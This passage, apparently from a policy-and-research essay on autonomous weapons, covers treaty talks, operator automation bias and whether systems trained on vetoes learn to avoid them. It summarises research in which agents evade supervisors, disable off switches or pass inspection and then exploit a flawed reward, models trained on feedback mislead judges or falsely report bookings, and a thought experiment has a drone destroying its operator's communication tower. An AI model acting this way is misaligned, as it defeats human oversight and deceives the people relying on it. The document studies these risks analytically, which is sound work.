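But learning can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. If the overnight change raised the error rate to 2%, the same 600 sorties would lead to 12 attacks on ambulances. If engineers instead took three days to issue a tested release, only 60 sorties would fly with the old fault, leading to an expected 0.6 attacks. So a fast release achieves most of the benefit and still gives engineers a chance to find new errors. A reusable drone usually has to return to base before its next sortie, and engineers could install the release there. The humanitarian argument therefore mainly supports quick releases, though it would support learning in use where drones stay out for long periods or enemy jamming prevents updates.

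A narrower ban would avoid several of these objections. States could prohibit unapproved learning in the functions that identify, select and attack targets, while allowing it in navigation. They could also allow changes that only make a weapon hold its fire more often, as Boothby's view suggests. Under these rules, a drone could lawfully learn to spare ambulances but not to attack lorries. This is easier to defend than a ban on all learning, though the drafters would still have to deal with overlapping functions, since a change to a drone's route can determine which vehicles it meets.

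### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference endorse the September elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Many states already supported turning the elements into law. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that 42 states, 14 of them NATO members, had issued a statement saying an earlier version was ready for negotiation. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, including 66 members of the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

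Britain did not join the 42 states, and in September it asked only for a mandate that would build on the group's results and have broad support. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria argued that more discussion would solve nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol.

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but talks ran through the night and finished just before 5am on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had pushed for negotiations on a binding treaty within a year. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections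 and argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

Jurist reported that delegates approved a draft final document giving the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. The group works "by consensus", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. States left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group will recommend one after it has drafted the text.

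The "collapse" in Bot Mutiny's headline refers to the attempt to secure treaty negotiations. The talks continue under a slightly stronger mandate than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that it was not a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a large majority could not outvote the objectors.

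The mission clause will presumably be open to negotiation when drafting begins in 2027. States that want a real limit on learning could propose replacing "human intervention" with a requirement that a person approve the change, and specifying that a shift in what the weapon recognises as a target counts as a change to its mission. Any of the 128 members could block either amendment. Any protocol the group agreed on would bind only the states that chose to join it.

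## Whether a system trained on vetoes learns to avoid them

Much of the case for new rules rests on the worry that software trained on its operators' vetoes might learn to attract fewer of them without getting better at choosing targets. Nobody is publicly known to have tested this on a weapon. Theorists have found that the effect of a supervisor overriding a system that is still learning depends on the learning algorithm and on how engineers record the intervention. Researchers have also trained language models to win people's approval and measured whether the models became more accurate or only more convincing.

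### What happens when a supervisor replaces an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent is the software that learns. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as "truck ahead, operator connected", and takes an action a, such as "attack" or "hold". It then receives a reward r, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

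The standard version of this model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the action the policy selects is the one that happens. A veto breaks this assumption. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) introduced the modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the policy is π. If a drone's policy selects "attack" 90% of the time and the operator refuses half of those attacks, the drone attacks 45% of the time and holds 55% of the time. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later made explicit that the agent in this model knows the state when it acts, but not whether a human will override it.

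Whether the agent learns to avoid vetoes depends on how the algorithm counts the replaced action. Suppose a drone can reach its target by an open route, where the operator has a radio link and vetoes half of the drone's attacks, or through a valley with no link. The drone receives a reward of 1 for attacking and 0 for holding fire, and loses 0.1 for the extra fuel the valley route requires. γ is 0.9.

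Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the relevant entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Q-learning therefore values the open route at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as if the best next action, attacking, would always go through. It values the valley at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the drone takes the open route however often the operator refuses.

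Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action actually taken next. Half the time that action is "hold", so the open route is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the drone learns to fly where nobody can refuse it. Langlois and Everitt call this version Empirical Sarsa. Their other version, Virtual Sarsa, updates using an action drawn from the policy itself, even if the supervisor would veto it, and the result matches Q-learning. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and compare their total reward rather than tracking individual steps, so they favour variants that fly through the valley.

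The valley is an example of what Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive, where an algorithm favours policies that lead to situations with less oversight. They also describe an adversarial policy incentive, where the algorithm favours policies that defeat the intervention on the spot, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. Evolution strategies have both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

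### Four algorithms under supervision

Langlois and Everitt checked this with a small simulated task. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and the reward has a flaw that it can exploit in both. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time.

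| Algorithm | Where it works | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Avoids going there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

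Evolution strategies produced an agent that passes inspection and then exploits the flaw in its reward when it matters. Langlois and Everitt write that the two lowest-scoring agents are arguably the most desirable, because their repeated failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

In another test, an agent could disable its off switch before a supervisor used it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two algorithms disabled it. But in a test where stepping on a bottle of whisky made the agent's later movements partly random, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and the others avoided it. The same tendency that keeps a drone from resisting a veto could lead it to ignore damage to its own rudder.

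The proofs also assume conditions that a weapon would not meet: a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair. A neural network shares its parameters between situations, so correcting its behaviour in one situation changes its behaviour in others.

### What safe interruptibility requires

The Q-learning result builds on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job when it learns, a trip outside is worth about 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted it to prefer the boxes outside.

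Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't, though a small change to its update rule fixes this. They also warned that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce another bias, so discarding every vetoed proposal would not be enough to solve the problem.

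"Safely Interruptible Agents" makes two assumptions that are awkward for weapons. The first is that the designers have already written a correct reward function. For a strike, that function would have to score military value, civilian harm and legality correctly, and operators have a veto largely because nobody can write one. The second is that an interruption must not be certain to work during learning, because otherwise the agent may never explore what happens past the point where it is interrupted. In the formal model, the probability that an interruption works stays below 1 and rises towards it over time. No commander should accept a drone that occasionally disregards a veto to improve its training, so this learning would have to take place in simulation.

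A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as the action. When a drone selects "attack" and the operator forces it to hold, the veto replaces the action. But a target aid's action is its proposal, which has already appeared on the operator's screen by the time the operator refuses it, so the refusal is a result of the action. Langlois and Everitt note that even Q-learning takes account of an intervention if its record shows the action from before the change. Q-learning trained on entries such as "proposed, refused, reward 0" would therefore also learn to avoid refusals.

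The proofs that a system will not learn to avoid vetoes apply only when developers keep vetoes out of its reward, so they offer no protection if a veto counts as a lost reward.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a better policy could easily be made safe. These include policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models on human feedback.

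### When deferring to the operator pays

Another approach is to give the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

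Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance that a strike is worth +1 and a 30% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the human always stops bad strikes and allows good ones, deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.7. The robot gains 0.3 by deferring because the human's decision gives it information it lacked.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e, or 0.7 − e. At an error rate of 20%, waiting is still better than acting without permission. At 30% the two are equal, and above that acting is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also prove that a robot certain of the action's value has a reason to bypass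 the human unless the human is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended these results to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

A target aid trained to collect approvals doesn't fit this game, because a refusal lowers the aid's reward, while the robot in the game uses a refusal as evidence about what the human wants. To get the game's result, developers would have to build a system that estimates the operator's aims and stays uncertain about them. Even then, the system would have less reason to defer if it came to estimate that the operator errs more often, and operators who lack context do make more errors.

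### The 2023 Air Force drone story

The best-known account of a weapon learning to avoid vetoes describes a simulated test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave the account at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. According to the conference report, which Willison (2023) quoted, the drone's task in his account was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, and the drone attacked its operator because the no-go decisions got in the way. In the passage that Gizmodo quoted, the drone then lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

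Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* records that the society added a correction to its website on 2 June, stating that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said his remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. DefenseScoop later asked national security and AI specialists to reflect on the miscommunication in *What the Pentagon can learn*.

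The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves. As a thought experiment, it illustrates an adversarial state incentive quite well, since nobody can veto the drone's attacks once the communication tower is gone. But the outcome also depends on conditions the story leaves out. The software must be able to fire at the tower, it must have tried this often enough in training to learn that doing so increases its reward, and the algorithm must count the attacks lost to vetoes. A target aid that can only rank vehicles and lay out a screen has much milder ways to avoid vetoes, which are also harder to notice.

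### Two explanations for a falling veto rate

A hypothetical target aid makes 100 ambiguous proposals, of which 40 are wrong. Operators catch 80% of the wrong proposals when they see the full context, such as the surrounding street and the last minute of video, and 40% when they don't. In this simplified example, they never reject a correct proposal.

With full context, operators veto 32 proposals and approve 8 wrong ones. If the software stops showing the context, vetoes fall by half to 16 and wrong approvals triple to 24.

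The veto rate would also halve if the model really improved. Suppose engineers retrain it so that only 20 of the 100 proposals are wrong, and the screen still shows everything. Operators catch 80% of those 20, so there are again 16 vetoes.

| Version | Wrong proposals | Vetoes | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full context | 40 | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| Original, context dropped | 40 | 16 | 24 | 60 |
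| Improved, full context | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80 |

The veto rate alone does not distinguish the second version from the third, although one leads to six times as many wrong approvals as the other. To tell them apart, someone has to establish which proposals were wrong, for example through independent audits or planted errors.

Training on approvals has the same flaw. Suppose the software shows the context with probability q, and each approval earns a reward of 1. With approval rates of 0.68 when the context is shown and 0.84 when it isn't, the expected reward per proposal is 0.68q + 0.84(1 − q), or 0.84 − 0.16q. Lowering q raises the reward, so training pushes q towards zero. This can occur without any plan to deceive, because some screens happen to omit the context, operators approve more of those proposals, and the algorithm makes such screens more common.

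The result changes if the reward depends on whether the target was correct. If only a correct strike adds 1, the original model scores 60 per 100 proposals with or without the context. If a wrong strike also subtracts 1, dropping the context lowers its score from 52 to 36, while the improved model scores 76. The incentive to hide context therefore comes from counting approvals, or targets destroyed, without checking whether the targets were correct. If operators sometimes rejected correct proposals, hiding context could still raise the score slightly by reducing those rejections.

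Using refusals as correction labels removes the direct reward for avoiding them, but missing context still affects the training data. Suppose developers also label each approved proposal "target". When operators have full context, 8 of the 68 approved examples are wrong (12%). When they don't, 24 of 84 are wrong (29%). The next model would learn from these labels and could repeat the errors that operators missed.

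Standard checks may not reveal bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the preference data used to train reward models, which predict what people will prefer. The reward signal halved only after one-sixth to one-third of the labels were corrupt, while the usual accuracy measure hardly changed. In a separate study, Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. The participants were comparing unfamiliar texts, which is quite different from judging targets, but the result is a reason not to treat a recorded choice as a reliable label.

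### Language models trained for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the worked case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues did this with a model of about 7 billion parameters that answered questions on long stories and argued for its answers. They also trained a model of similar size to write programs. An automatic stand-in for human checking rewarded this second model, counting a program as correct if it passed two simple tests.

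People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions for each task, before and after it was trained. The 35 judges of the stories had three minutes per question, and the 10 programming students had ten. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but accuracy barely improved. When a story answer was wrong, the share of judges who accepted it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests even when it was wrong.

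*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found important problems with the experiment behind these numbers. The reward models were not given the stories, and the language model received such short extracts that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

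The re-examination repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, full stories and a prompt encouraging step-by-step reasoning. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

The researchers also cut the stories short again but kept the newer model. The misleading pattern did not return, though the model learned to do little better than guess. They did not repeat the human study, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

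The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Together with the re-examination, it suggests that a model gains from persuasion when the scorer can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but gains more from accuracy when the scorer can. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an evaluator who cannot observe the truth can only reward answers that match their own best guess. An operator with a cropped image and a few seconds to decide is more like the reward model that lacked the story than the one that had it.

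### Feedback from users and filters on the training data

The re-examination in ICLR Blogposts accepts that training on feedback from a system's own users can produce manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on this. Micah Carroll, one of its lead authors, also advised on the re-examination.

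Williams and colleagues repeatedly had a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters talk to simulated users, then trained it on their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave it to them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

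The researchers also tried a kind of veto on the training data. They used a second language model to find harmful conversations, which they either discarded or used as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did not help much in the therapy setting. Public tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the originals.

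This filter shows that labelling the obvious bad cases as negative examples doesn't always remove the incentive behind them, although the filter is not an operator's veto. For target aids, a filter might catch screens that leave out a whole video but miss ones that show it a few seconds late.

The experiment used simulated users, and in some settings they rewarded bad behaviour more readily than most people would. The 2% result partly answers this objection, because it suggests that training can produce the bad behaviour even when only a small group of users can be influenced. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points to other evidence that some forms of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, grow stronger after preference training.

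### Judging by outcomes and by the full record

Later work has looked for ways to remove the incentive. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. The second method also did better in an online study with real participants.

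The military equivalent would be to score a proposal after someone has established what the drone hit. This is the verified reward in the worked case, and it removes most of the gain from hiding context. But a vetoed strike has no outcome to inspect, so investigators would need other evidence to learn whether the refused truck was military. Damage assessments can also be late or wrong, and the system can learn from a wrong strike only after the harm is done.

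In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave a monitoring model the complete record of an agent's actions, including steps hidden from the ordinary evaluator. A separate verifier checked the monitor's flags, and the agent lost reward for those the verifier confirmed. In tests reported in November 2026 on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also increased task success without deception by 15.3% in a search test and 39.8% in a shopping test.

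Their theory requires the expected penalty to exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's limited view. In the worked case, dropping the context gains the agent 0.16 approvals per proposal. If a monitor detects half the omissions, the penalty for each detected omission must exceed 0.32. If it detects only a tenth, the penalty must exceed 1.6. The monitor must also be accurate enough, because a fallible one can teach a system to avoid detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) names both honesty and evasion as possible results in its title. Researchers have also found that some language-model agents act covertly against the people or systems overseeing them.

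### How far the results carry over to weapons

The comparison is weakest for a small vision model that only scores images, because it can't write a persuasive argument or invent a booking. If other software fixes the screen layout and the time allowed for a decision, training can't change q in the worked case. The model could still learn to propose the kinds of wrong target that operators tend to miss, because operators approve those as well as correct ones.

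The comparison is closer for software that summarizes the evidence, chooses which images to show or decides when to send a proposal. A language model that plans missions or briefs an operator could do all of these. Its situation would also be closer to that of the model in Williams and colleagues than to ordinary RLHF, where the model usually has no information about individual paid annotators and so can only learn what works on average. A target aid may serve the same crew for months, and if its inputs show who is on duty, it could learn to send doubtful proposals to the crew member who refuses least often.

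Operators should be harder to manipulate than simulated customers because they have training, legal duties and a serious reason to refuse, though they may also suffer from automation bias. Armed forces can also investigate mistakes that a shopping website would never examine. But the published experiments mostly used small models, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. None of the experiments measured how often the problem would arise in a weapon, so their percentages should not be used as forecasts.

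The amount of data is probably not much of an obstacle. A fleet of 500 drones, each making ten proposals per sortie, would record 5,000 decisions each time it flew. After two rounds, it would match the 10,000 comparisons in Liang and colleagues' training set. Vetoes would be the smaller share of these decisions, but the system can learn from approvals too.

The problem can also arise in a system that does not learn during use. Williams and colleagues collected feedback from one version of their model, trained the next version on it and repeated the process, much as engineers would if they retrained a target aid every week and installed each new model as an update. A ban on learning during operations would not stop that cycle. But it would give engineers time to check whether a lower veto rate came from better proposals, if they had kept a record of what each operator saw.

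## Whether operators can judge a system that keeps changing

Even a system with no incentive to avoid vetoes can be hard to judge. An operator who approves or refuses targets needs enough time to examine them and some information from outside the system. They need a fairly accurate idea of when the system fails, because nobody can check every proposal with equal care. They also need to be free to refuse, which is doubtful if training, orders or fear for their own lives push them to agree. The US directive's requirements for interfaces and operator training address some of these needs but don't guarantee that they are met.

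People also misjudge targets without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were moving in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but still wants people to decide whether to kill.

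### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot units used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had software that did not learn from their crews. The units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These were two of their 11 engagements, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable.

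The Tornado crew died on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry, the Patriot crew's radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification request and got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, which their rules allowed. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained, had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

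John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes the second loss in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the order would lead to a launch or forgot under pressure. The software hadn't changed, but under the new standby procedure, ordering launchers to "ready" could make them fire.

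Investigators blamed equipment and training as well as the operators' trust. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that combat identification systems performed poorly. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

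Hawley mainly criticizes the Army. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and staffed the system with less experienced crews, although he had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. Training rewarded crews for completing rote drills. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. The case also shows how limited the freedom to refuse can be, since the Army taught its crews to trust the system and then proposed to punish an officer for not overruling it.

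US air defence units already had to keep "positive human control" over their weapons. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But training did not get much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script. He doesn't say the upgrades caused them, and the same weaknesses in training and vigilance would be enough to explain them.

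### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people either to follow a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have followed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. Michael Horowitz, a former official, oversaw the 2023 update of the US directive. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.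 A label described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

People with the least AI experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave operators knowing just enough to trust a system too much. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on real experts.

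Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences in background.

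Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. They say they counted only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials almost match the number of all easy trials with AI advice, about 520 for the cadets and 1,580 for the public. If they did include every trial, a person who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

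The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). The cadets were also students earning a little course credit, in conditions very different from those of a tired crew in combat. Still, Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which shows how little research exists on the people who would use these systems.

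Rejecting a machine's output can also be disastrous. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the same case to argue that flaws in procurement and software development contribute to military accidents. The two explanations are compatible, since a crew is more likely to reject correct information if the software presents it badly.

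### How a better model can make a worse team

Operators can learn to work around a system's faults if the faults stay the same. A crew might discover that a targeting aid often mistakes lorries under tarpaulins for tanks, and double-check those proposals. An update can make that knowledge useless or misleading, even if the new model makes fewer errors.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the computer work out the correct answer, which earned nothing. Players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

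Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 of the 150 rounds, and then an update raised this to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which added no new kinds of error, while others got an incompatible one, which made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's score. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, until players learned the new pattern.

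The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares. Marvin at first gets those wrong, and the player accepts its answers on the other 80. In the extreme incompatible case below, all of Marvin's new errors are on objects for which the player has learned to trust its answers.

| Version | Errors per 100 objects | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
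|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 blue squares | 320 cents | – |
| Compatible update | 15 of the blue squares | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| Incompatible update | 15 other objects | 20 cents | 340 cents |

A beginner who accepted every answer from the incompatible version would earn 100 cents, so for a while the experienced player would do worse than the beginner.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often retraining introduces new errors in real prediction tasks. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. In the extreme example above, the score is 65/80, or 81%. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models performed better overall, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Routine retraining would probably change a target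 aid less, since its first model would have learned from far more than 200 examples.

The game was a simplification, played by online workers with imaginary objects. Real operators can recognise some mistakes for themselves, which should weaken the effect. But players found out immediately whether accepting an answer had been right, which made the game easier than combat, where operators often lack such prompt feedback.

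Players also had 75 rounds with each version. At ten proposals per sortie, 75 decisions would take seven or eight sorties, and a drone that adjusted itself after each one would have changed several times by then. This matters less if the adjustments leave the pattern of errors mostly intact, but somebody would have to check that they do.

### Whether people notice an update

Operators can start to relearn a system only if they know it has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to match faces in American Civil War photographs using search results from one of two face-recognition models. The model could change between trials without warning. After each trial, participants said whether they thought it had changed, and they were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed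 and 62% of the time when it hadn't.

The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches, while the newer one returned 20 and was much more accurate. But when people chose from the results, the share of correct matches they found rose only from 56% to 63%, and the share of their choices that were correct stayed at about 81%. Participants couldn't tell when the newer model was in use, but they still rated it as more accurate, so they had some sense of its quality.

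Participants in this study completed only eight trials and had little chance to get used to either model, so the study was not a repeat of the Marvin experiment. It still suggests that armed forces shouldn't rely on operators to detect an unannounced update. An operator who sees a strange proposal can't easily tell whether the model has changed or the target is unusual.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the difficulty of understanding what an update has changed "update opacity". In one example, a doctor works at two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system but update it separately on local data. The doctor enters identical symptoms at both and gets different diagnoses. Drones that learn separately could likewise respond differently to the same input, so an operator who transferred between units could find that experience with the first drone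 was a poor guide to the second.

### The case for updates, notices and retraining

Operators might still be better off with a system that changes. If a model keeps making an error that operators have reported, they must guard against it on every shift, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for long periods when little happens. An update that removes the error gives them less to watch for. If the update adds no new errors, it is compatible, and compatible updates helped in the Marvin game.

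Developers can also train updates for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues penalized the new model during training for getting a case wrong that the old model had got right. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. After that, avoiding surprises for the user meant giving up more accuracy. For a target aid, some loss might be worthwhile if it kept errors where crews already expected them.

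Updating systems in response to operators' experience would help too. Hawley criticises the Pentagon's usual practice of fixing detailed requirements early and moving in one direction through development, testing and deployment. Ding quotes a Navy review of a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the USS John McCain. The review found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators who were proficient with older equipment. Both criticisms support such updates, but the Navy's also shows that a new version can create problems for people who knew the old one well.

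People check reliable systems less, so after an update improves a targeting aid, its operator may be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The evidence on change notices is mixed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites a study in which simply telling users about an update helped repair their trust after failures. That is useful if the new version is reliable, but a notice that led operators to trust a worse model would do harm.

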